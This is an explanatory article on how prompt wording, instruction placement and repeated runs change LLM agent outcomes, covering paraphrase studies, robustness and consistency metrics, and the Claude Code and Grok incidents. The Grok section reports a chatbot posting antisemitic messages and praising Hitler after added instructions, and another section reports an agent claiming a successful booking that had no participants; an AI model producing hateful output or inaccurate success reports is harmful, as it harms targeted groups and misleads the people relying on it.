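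In the refund table, the global span is 0 and the local span is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75, so the fraction is 1. The fraction would be 0 if the same wording were best in every case and another were worst in every case. Sadrieh trained versions of four Llama and Qwen3 models and tested them on 11 datasets. The fraction averaged 54%, so a comparison of average scores would miss more than half of the sensitivity. The fraction was lower in the larger Qwen3 model (41%, compared with 66% in the smaller one) but differed little between the two Llama models. Sadrieh scored answers by their overlap with a reference text, so some of this sensitivity may again come from grading.

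The individual answer matters most to the person whose case is being decided. In another of Alkaeed's examples, a 72-year-old smoker has a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. The model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original prompt, but diagnosed pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) when the same sentences were reordered. This is one example from a study of older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

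None of these experiments included a model released in 2026, so they can't show how often wording changes the answers of today's leading models. The paraphrase tests by Rabanser and colleagues include models from 2026, but they test agents.

### Why equivalent prompts give different results

Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The last one determines the scores for the next token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the log-probability of an answer y as a function of the hidden state h. If two wordings produce the hidden states h₀ and h₁, a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its tangent, gives

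log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log p(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient ∇log p shows how strongly the log-probability responds to a small change in the hidden state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product on the right can't be larger than the product of the two lengths:

|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log p(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If this upper bound is close to zero, two wordings must therefore give nearly the same probability, within the limits of the approximation. Liu and Chu found that the bound is not close to zero. An image classifier that they trained moved pictures of the same kind closer together over most of its layers, but language models moved equivalent prompts further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the prompts' hidden states grew from almost 0 to about 70. The gradient became smaller in later layers, but not by enough to keep the bound close to zero.

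The upper bound can be high even when the actual difference in probability is small. The tangent is also reliable only over short distances, and 70 may be too far. Liu and Chu therefore tested the idea directly by running the model on one wording, replacing its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from the other wording, and letting the remaining layers continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state three quarters of the way through the model reduced the difference to 0.73, a factor of about 2.

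This confirms that the difference passes through the hidden states, but that would be true of any such network. Copying everything the model has computed from one wording to the other would make the outputs identical, so copying part of it should bring them closer. The experiment doesn't establish that the growing distance between prompts makes language models unusually sensitive. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most agents have.

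Liu and Chu also found that typing errors usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then synonyms. They attribute this to the tokenizer, which splits a misspelt word into different tokens, whereas a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged.

Su and colleagues looked for a cause in how the model uses its examples. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of keys and values and asked for the value of one key. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the separator. With line breaks, the right key had 25% more influence on the output than with spaces. Familiarity may play a part, since the line break was by far the most common of the separators they counted in a public training dataset. But the exclamation mark, which was not included in that count, also worked well.

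### Training and prompting remedies

One remedy for prompt sensitivity is to train a model on several wordings of every task, but Sadrieh found that the wordings partly work against each other. Training computes a gradient for the model's parameters, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the gradients from at least two wordings pointed in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters. This figure exaggerates the conflict, because a parameter counts even if only one of up to 15 wordings differs from the rest. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size, which is a more useful measure of the conflict.

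Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES reduces this cancellation. For each wording, it discards the smallest 20% of the gradient's entries. For each parameter, it then adds up the remaining values across wordings and averages only those with the same sign as the sum. If three wordings produce changes of +0.6, +0.4 and −0.7 to one parameter, the ordinary average is +0.1. Their sum is positive, so Prompt-TIES leaves out the −0.7 and makes a change of +0.5. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards entries at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

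The two methods nearly halved the variance in each question's scores across wordings, with little loss of accuracy. This was in the models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, where Sadrieh trained every parameter. In two models with 8 billion parameters, Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters. Sadrieh recommends the methods only when training every parameter. Ordinary training on several wordings gave the highest accuracy but didn't reliably make individual answers more stable.

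Sadrieh also tried an existing method, CoIN, that trains the model to give equivalent prompts similar hidden states. If Liu and Chu are right, this should help, but it didn't reliably help on new tasks. The experiment isn't a clean test of their account, because the version Sadrieh used compared the hidden states at the end of the answer, where they reflected the answer more than the prompt.

Su and colleagues saw no benefit from training Llama-3.2-3B on randomly varied separators, but there was little room for improvement. After ordinary training on the same data, the model's MMLU scores differed by only about 1 point between separators. After training with random separators, they differed by about 2 points and were slightly lower overall.

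Most agent developers can't retrain their provider's model, but they can change the prompt. Su and colleagues added a line stating which character separated the examples. This raised the average score in every case they tested, for example from 52% to 78% for Llama-3.1-70B on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The added line didn't always make the model less sensitive to the choice of separator. On the same test, the gap between the best and worst separators shrank from 40 to 18 points for the 70B model but grew from 29 to 46 points for the 8B model.

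A developer can also ask the model the same question in several wordings and take the majority answer. In the refund table, a vote among the three wordings would decide all four cases correctly, although each wording alone gets one wrong. The vote works there because no two wordings fail on the same case. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the wordings share, and using three wordings means paying for three answers.

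## Prompt changes in working agents

Taking a majority vote across several prompt wordings is harder once the model acts, because three runs of the refund agent could pay the customer three times. Mistakes also spread further, because each pass starts from the results of earlier ones. Tests on single answers therefore can't show how often a new wording makes a whole task fail.

### A score for whole tasks

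Rabanser and colleagues run each task with its original instruction and again with paraphrases, then compare the agent's accuracy. Their prompt-robustness score is a ratio capped at 1:

R = min(accuracy on paraphrased instructions / accuracy on original instructions, 1)

An agent that completes 80% of tasks with the original instructions and 60% with the paraphrases scores 0.75.

GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. The main results use a style that imitates hurried typing, with abbreviations, small errors and sentence fragments. In τ-bench, which simulates the customer, the researchers also told the simulator to keep the paraphrase's style in its later messages.

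Some paraphrases change more than the style. In a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, one paraphrase names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the city. In a stronger style, which the main results don't use, a customer who would like to leave after 11 AM becomes one who wants "nothing before 11 AM". Such changes can raise or lower accuracy even if the agent isn't sensitive to wording.

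The 15 models differed widely in prompt robustness, and the newest ones did only modestly better than older ones. They differed much less when the researchers made tool calls fail at random or changed the format of the data, and most scores on those tests were close to 1. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents recover from a timeout but fail after a casual rephrasing.

The effect also depended on the type of task. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but the same style of paraphrase caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and code. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to how much freedom each benchmark gives the agent. A customer-service agent has few valid sequences of tool calls, so it usually follows one of them even if it reads the request slightly differently.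 An agent on the open web may respond to the same small difference by choosing another search strategy, and each page it then reads takes it further from the answer.

This is plausible, but the study didn't test it by varying the freedom within one benchmark. The benchmarks also differ in other ways. A τ-bench agent can ask the simulated customer what a message means, while a GAIA agent has only the question and any attached files. The researchers also excluded τ-bench tasks with known errors, which left only 26, compared with 165 on GAIA, so small losses are harder to detect on τ-bench.

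### What a perfect score can hide

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on ten cases, first with the original wording and then with a paraphrase:

| Refund cases | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | right | right |
| 7 and 8 | right | wrong |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | right |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The score is 0.8/0.8 = 1, although the outcome changed for four customers out of ten. The score compares averages, so losses and gains cancel out.

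Because the score is capped at 1, it doesn't show when paraphrases improve accuracy. If paraphrases raised accuracy from 60% to 75%, the ratio would be 1.25 but the score would be 1, and the developer wouldn't see that accuracy was 15 points lower with the original wording. Averaging across paraphrases can also hide one that works very badly. If accuracy is 80% on four paraphrases and 40% on a fifth, the average is 72%, and an agent with 80% accuracy on the original wording scores 0.9.

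A developer can count the outcomes that change after a prompt edit, but has to compare that count with the number that change between two runs of the original prompt.

### Twenty-nine ways to ask for a book

Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, tested which kinds of rewording harm agents' performance. Their agents worked in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has to find and move objects, for example "put a book in sidetable". The researchers combined ten ways of expressing the action with three ways of naming the objects. One of the 30 combinations was the original wording, which left 29 paraphrase types. Applied to 226 instructions, these types produced 6,554 new ones.

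Success rates were 21 to 52% lower than with the original instructions. The table shows five of the larger models. GiGPO, PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods, which train a model by rewarding successful attempts. The last column is the second success rate divided by the first, as in the score by Rabanser and colleagues.

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3-24B | 80.7% | 63.8% | 0.79 |
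| Qwen3-14B | 82.1% | 60.1% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GiGPO | 95.8% | 61.8% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with PPO | 86.0% | 49.8% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO | 75.8% | 50.9% | 0.67 |

Training on the standard instructions put a 7-billion-parameter model well ahead of a 14-billion-parameter one, but paraphrasing the instructions removed most of that lead.

Synonyms for objects caused most of the losses. Replacing "book" with "hardcover book" did little harm, but when "book" became "novel", the trained 7B models typically succeeded in fewer than 20% of tasks. When Kim and colleagues gave the models the full list of object names and asked which one a synonym meant, they chose correctly nearly 80% of the time, so they hadn't lost the vocabulary. But when the right object was in view, the trained agents took it in over 90% of cases if the instruction used its original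 name and in only 20 to 56% if it used a synonym.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to objects the agent has not yet seen. An agent looking for a novel finds an object labelled "book", but an object labelled "novel" may still be in an unopened drawer. Their remedy, BINDIntent, is a small program outside the model. It compares the meaning of the customer's word with each label seen so far, and estimates the probability that the best match will remain the best after the agent has searched everywhere. As that probability rises, the program becomes more likely to replace the word in the instruction with the best-matching label. This raised the success rate of the GiGPO model from 61.8% to 77.4% without retraining or extra model calls.

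The drops are probably larger than a leading model would show, since the models were small and several had been trained on fixed sentence templates. Some paraphrases are also poor instructions, such as "Is the book in the sidetable yet?", which could be an ordinary question. Even so, the results weaken the idea that a constrained task protects an agent from changes in wording. The household has a fixed set of object names, yet agents failed because the user chose a different name. A refund agent could fail in the same way if a customer writes "earphones" and `check_policy` accepts only the category "headphones".

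Some changes of wording also change the task, and a change in behaviour is then appropriate. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents based on ten models the files of invented public services, such as a city's participatory budget. With open-ended prompts like "Do what you want.", 18.7% of runs produced a document or a task of the agent's own choosing. When agents were asked for a short summary file, 86.0% did. When they were asked to look at the files and see what needed doing, 19% did. The models included GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which are no longer current. The prompts set different tasks, so the result doesn't measure prompt sensitivity, but a member of staff who writes "have a look at the proposals" may well expect a report.

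### The same instruction in a different place

An instruction can also lose its effect when it moves to another part of the prompt. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found this in *Experience Rot*, a study of agents whose tools change without notice. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting and correctly enters the participants in a field called `attendees`. The calendar service then renames the field `guests`. In the next task, the agent writes `attendees` again. The service accepts the call but ignores the unknown field, and the agent reports a successful booking for a meeting with no participants.

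The researchers tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, on a calendar, a task list and a mail client. They then added help in different places and measured success on the task after the change. In these tests, the agent could search the current documentation, which contained the answer.

| Addition | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Instruction to check the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% |
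| The same instruction, at the end of the final task message | 99% |
| The documentation itself, in the system prompt or tool description | 54–55% |
| The documentation itself, in the final task message | 99% |

Putting the instruction in the system prompt worked worse than giving no instruction. Agents followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks, before the change, but in only 4% of the final ones. Xu and colleagues have not established the cause. Perhaps the earlier search left the old documentation in the conversation, which made a second search seem unnecessary. One model wrote before its call that it "already know[s] the format from the previous search".

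If that is right, the two conditions differed in more than position. The instruction in the system prompt was present during both tasks and changed how the agent did the first one, whereas the instruction in the task message arrived only after the service had changed. The similar gap for the documentation suggests that position has an effect of its own.

Better placement of the instruction helps little if the documentation lacks the information agents need. Putting it in the task message made every agent search, but success rose only from 23% to 25% when the documentation gave the range of a value (for example, that a priority is a number from 1 to 4) and not its meaning. The instruction also raised the average number of model calls per task from 2.9 to 3.6 when nothing had changed. With incomplete documentation, an instruction to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch was more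 useful, raising success to 69% at 10.6 calls per task.

Earlier messages can influence an agent as strongly as instructions do. Xu and colleagues replaced an agent's own earlier task with a hand-written one that ended by reading back the result. Agents then read back the result in 84% of the final tasks, compared with 30% when the earlier task was their own, and their success rate rose from 46% to 88%.

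The findings suggest that the refund agent may follow a rule such as "check the policy before every refund" less reliably after handling several customers in one conversation. Xu and colleagues suggest that the harness put the up-to-date documentation, or a brief reminder to consult it, next to each request instead of in the system prompt. Where the documentation may be incomplete, they consider it safer to check the result.

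### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that its coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected the company's Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API that developers use to call the models directly.

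| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

In the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered Opus 4.6's default effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort made performance slightly worse and waits much shorter. Users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and most of them never changed the setting back.

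The second change was meant to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns the model has a record of why it made each edit and tool call. Anthropic also caches prompts, storing the processed text for a while so that the next request costs less. After an hour without activity, the cached copy is gone and the whole conversation needs processing again. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning a single time, when a user returned to such a session.

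Because of a bug, the software kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. The agent continued to act, but with less and less record of why. According to Anthropic, this caused the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that users had reported. The deletions also prevented caching, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

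The third change was to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor, so before releasing it, Anthropic added a line that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after its release.

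Anthropic doesn't name that evaluation or say how many runs produced the 3% figure, and confirming a small drop takes many runs. It also doesn't explain how the limit did harm. Text between tool calls stays in the context, so shorter explanations may have given the model less information for choosing the next call. Anthropic says that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same line might be harmless in another prompt.

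The three changes reached different users at different times, and together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. The first two overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. During that period, a programmer who used the default effort and returned to a session after a long lunch had both problems, while a colleague who had selected high effort and started a new session had neither. The old default returned on 7 April, but the bug remained for three more days, so continued complaints could easily have made it seem that the effort setting wasn't to blame.

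Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce. One was an internal experiment with message queues. The other changed how the program displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers missed it even when they tested external builds. A test that starts a new session can't trigger a bug that requires an hour of inactivity. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and the engineers took more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the code and all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

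### Grok, July 2025

The Claude Code prompt contained a line that Anthropic had chosen and tested. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, old instructions accidentally entered the prompt of the chatbot Grok, which replies publicly on the social network X when a user tags it. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), engineers updated code upstream of the bot at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. The update added deprecated instructions to the prompt but did not change the language model itself. The instructions remained there for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot.

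A repost of the full statement, *groks instructies*, lists 11 added instructions. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and tested the instructions to find the cause. It blamed three. One encouraged the bot to offend people who are "politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. In xAI's account, these instructions led the bot to put engagement above its core values and repeat views already present in a thread, including hate speech. Two of the three would look harmless to a reviewer, but an instruction to match a user's tone can cause harm when the user is an extremist.

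xAI deleted the instructions and simulated the threads that had set off the bad replies, to check that they no longer did. It also added monitoring and new steps before each release.

Outsiders could not fully check this account. Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about political correctness had never appeared in xAI's published prompt history. That fits xAI's claim that other code added the line, but it also means that the published history was not a full record of what the model received. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*, reports a second change at about the same time, when xAI added a public instruction over the 4 July weekend to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised prompt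 still contained such an instruction, limited to claims with solid evidence. xAI has not published its test results, so outsiders cannot tell how much the 4 July weekend change contributed.

Willison (2025) quotes xAI as saying that when users later asked the new model Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme from the earlier incident. The company changed the prompt again, this time in a public update.

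xAI had already promised to control its prompts. In May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recalls. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked what had become of xAI's promise that nobody would be able to modify the prompts without review. A review of the prompt file would not have been enough in July, because the instructions came from code that ran before the bot.

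### Why a prompt may not suit the next model

Developers often add a line to a system prompt to correct a habit of the model they are using. The line can cause errors when they switch to a model without that habit. Suppose the refund agent's first model issues refunds too readily, and the developer adds, "Never issue a refund unless you are certain." The model then issues refunds at about the right rate. The next model is already more cautious, and with the same line it passes ordinary cases to the staff.

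Anthropic says that each of its models behaves slightly differently, and that it adjusts Claude Code before every release. A prompt change written for one model can also harm another. Anthropic wrote the length limit for the wordier Opus 4.7 but also applied it to two older models, and the performance of Opus 4.6 fell as well.

Sclar and colleagues found that a prompt format that suits one model often doesn't suit another. Kim and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B agents that started from the same model and differed only in their later training. The agent trained with PPO beat the one trained with GRPO by 10 points on the original instructions but scored slightly lower on the paraphrases. A new model may therefore respond differently to the same prompt even if it shares most of its training with the old one.

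### Controls on prompt changes

After the April incident, Anthropic announced tighter controls on Claude Code's system prompt. It made prompt changes easier to review and audit, and said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change. It would also continue to test the effect of individual lines and release risky changes gradually. Anthropic has not published data on how well these controls work, but each addresses a weakness exposed by one of the two incidents.

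Version control keeps every version of a prompt with its date and author, so a developer can compare two versions and restore the old one. Outsiders can use such a record too. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat products, and Willison converted them into a version history to list the changes between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. For an agent, the record should include both the file that the developer edited and the assembled prompt that the model received. If xAI had compared the assembled prompts before and after 11 PM on 7 July, it would have seen the 11 extra instructions at once. Willison argued that xAI's public record should update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

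To find a harmful line, developers use ablation: they remove one line at a time and repeat the tests. This can miss lines that have the same effect. Suppose the refund agent's prompt says "Keep replies under 50 words" and also "Don't explain your steps", and either line is enough to make the agent skip some checks:

| Lines in the prompt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Both | 80% |
| Only the first | 80% |
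| Only the second | 80% |
| Neither | 92% |

If either of two prompt lines is enough to cause a problem, removing only one changes nothing, so both seem harmless. Removing lines in pairs would reveal the problem, but the number of tests grows quickly with the number of lines. The 11 instructions added to Grok's prompt allow 11 single removals, 55 pairs and 2,048 combinations in all. Developers can reduce the work by first removing whole blocks of lines, such as everything added since the last good version.

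Developers need to test prompt changes on each model because the same line in a prompt can help one model and harm another. Anthropic now also directs that a change written for one model should apply only to that model. The choice of tests matters as much as their number. The length limit passed several weeks of evaluations but failed one in a broader set.

In a gradual release, the developer gives the new prompt to a small share of users and waits before extending it to everyone. Anthropic calls this wait a soak period. It allows time for rare conditions, such as an hour of inactivity, to occur. If the developer chooses the users at random, the remaining users serve as a comparison group over the same days, so an unusual week of requests affects both groups equally.

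Gradual releases can also recreate the confusion of March and April, because users again have different versions at the same time. Three independent changes, each switched on for only some users, produce eight versions of the agent. The developer can separate the effects of the changes only if the trace of every run records which ones were active.

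## How outcomes and tool calls vary across repeated runs

Suppose two refund agents each handle 90% of their cases correctly. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every case. Agent B always gets nine cases in ten right and always gets the tenth wrong. A test that runs each case once can't tell them apart, but repeated runs can:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
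| pass@8 (at least one success in eight runs) | almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 (eight successes in eight runs) | 43% | 90% |

Agent A's pass^8, the chance that it succeeds on all eight runs of a case, is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. Any case may fail on any day, so Agent A's developer can't identify the failing cases and send them to the staff, as Agent B's developer can. But if a program can check each answer and let the agent try again, Agent A is the better choice.

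Programmers use pass@k in code generation, where unit tests identify the attempt that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where the agent has to get every customer's case right.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

A developer doesn't know an agent's true chance of success, and has to estimate it by running each task n times and counting the successes, c. Yao and colleagues use these estimates, averaged over all tasks:

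pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the first formula gives the share of groups of k recorded runs that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs, there are 120 groups of three, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120 ≈ 0.47. The estimate of pass@3 is 1, because there are only two failures and every group of three therefore includes at least one success.

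Counting groups of k runs gives estimates of pass^k and pass@k that are correct on average over repeated evaluations. Each group consists of k independent runs, so it has exactly the right chance of containing only successes, and averaging over the groups doesn't change that. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) confirms this for pass@k. Using the observed success rate directly, which would give a pass^3 of 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, overestimates pass^k on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. The same shortcut underestimates pass@k, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out.

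Pass^k also has to be calculated for each task before averaging across tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run and about 25% of them in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time, which puts it between Agent A and Agent B.

The runs in τ-bench are not strictly identical, because the simulated customer's messages vary. The benchmark's pass^k therefore includes some sensitivity to changed wording.

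### Occasional and dependable success in 2026

The gap between pass@k and pass^k remains large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks, and reports 20 runs of each task per model:

| Model | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

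Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came second at 46.9% but ranked fifth on average success, at 58.3%, so choosing a model by average success would have missed one of the two most dependable.

These pass^20 figures are probably somewhat too high, because the shortcut counts a task with 19 successes in 20 runs as 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 instead of zero. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks, which is 8.7% of the total, while the shortcut gives 11.8%. Correcting the figures would widen the gap.

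A small gap can also mean that an agent fails consistently. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash had no gap on the 18 tasks labelled "divert" because it failed all three attempts at each. GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on "go" tasks than on "stop" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" tasks.

Comparing average scores across repeats of a whole benchmark can miss this variation because, as with changes of wording, a steady average can hide changes in individual results. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, GPT-5.4's average success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points over three complete repeats. Some of that may have come from the grading, since an LLM judge's scores had a standard deviation of almost 1 point when it graded the same fixed runs three times. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*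 (2026), which tests agents that use a scientific simulator, describes a case where the average had a standard deviation of 5.5 points while 59% of the questions switched between right and wrong.

### Scores for consistency

Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy. They run each of T tasks K times, calculate the success rate p̂ for each task, and define outcome consistency as

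C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time should score 0.

With five runs, no task can actually score 0, because five runs can't split evenly:

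| Successes in five runs | Score | Chance for a coin-flip agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 2/32 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 | 10/32 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 | 20/32 |

A coin-flip agent therefore scores, on average, 1 × 2/32 + 0.36 × 10/32 + 0.04 × 20/32 = 0.2. Its expected score with K runs is 1/K, so scores from different numbers of runs aren't comparable. Agent A's score should be 0.64 but would be about 0.71 with five runs. Agent B would score 1.

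Two further scores compare the paths that the agent took, or trajectories. Both average over every pair of runs of the same task:

C_traj,d = 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence

C_traj,s = 1 − average (edit distance / length of the longer run)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, ignoring the order. It is 0 if the proportions are the same and 1 if the runs have no type of action in common. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into the other's.

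Suppose the refund agent calls `look_up_order`, `check_policy` and `issue_refund` in one run, and swaps the first two calls in another. Both runs make the same calls, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements, and each sequence has three calls, so the second score is 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33.

A fourth score covers resources such as money, time and API calls. It is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the types of resource.

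### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues computed these scores for the same 15 models, using the same 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks as in their paraphrase tests. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, which removes most of the variation from sampling. Agents run at higher temperatures may therefore be less consistent than those tested here.

Outcome consistency was low across the models, and newer models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents were better at repeating the same types of action than at repeating their order, a pattern that the researchers call "what but not when". The team's online dashboard gives figures for single models, for example in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku:

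| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Types of action | Order of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.883 | 0.815 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.857 | 0.754 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.760 | 0.613 |

These numbers fit three runs per task, although the paper describes five. An accuracy of 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs (three for each of the 26 tasks), and no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five for each task) gives that percentage. With three runs per task, the consistency scores mean that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven.

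The agents performed very differently, even though the difference between five and seven tasks is small. GPT-5.5 must have solved at least 18 tasks in every run. Claude 3 Haiku solved at most three in every run and failed at least 16 in every run.

Smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, the two agents with the highest overall consistency had accuracies of only 35% and 20%. But a weak agent can also score well on consistency because many tasks are too hard for it and it fails them every time. The researchers give this explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks.

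Resource use varied more between runs on GAIA than on τ-bench. GPT-5.5's resource score of 0.840 on τ-bench corresponds to an average coefficient of variation (CV) of about 17%. The five most consistent agents on GAIA scored between 0.66 and 0.69, or an average CV of about 37 to 42%.

*New Paper*, an earlier blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported outcome consistency of 30 to 75%. That range is out of date because the team later corrected a mistake in how its preprint calculated the score.

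### Would higher accuracy solve the problem?

An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one could argue that measuring consistency separately is unnecessary because better models will be more consistent anyway.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but point out that current agents are far from it. Until agents reach it, two with the same accuracy can differ as much as Agents A and B. The researchers also expect developers to keep creating harder benchmarks, so accuracy on the leading tests may stay well below 100%.

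By their formula, an agent with average accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 60% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, so accuracy is almost no guide to it. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so the objection holds only when accuracy is very high and the two measures converge.

Even 99% accuracy may be too low for an agent that works alone. If the shop's agent decides 1,000 refunds a day, it makes ten mistakes a day at 99%, one a day at 99.9%, and one every 100 days at 99.999%. In their post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that unpredictability stops mattering for autonomous, high-stakes work somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level, because they expect each tenfold reduction in errors to be as hard as the one before, but they say they could be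 wrong. The Thinkingbox results suggest that the leading models of 2026 are still far below that level, at least on business tasks.

### Same tools, different arguments

Abel Yagubyan's *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* measures both the order of an agent's actions and what the agent writes into each call, which a score for order alone doesn't capture. Yagubyan gave six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, 19 office tasks such as finding a contact and sending an email. Each model ran each task ten times at temperature 1, which produced 1,140 traces.

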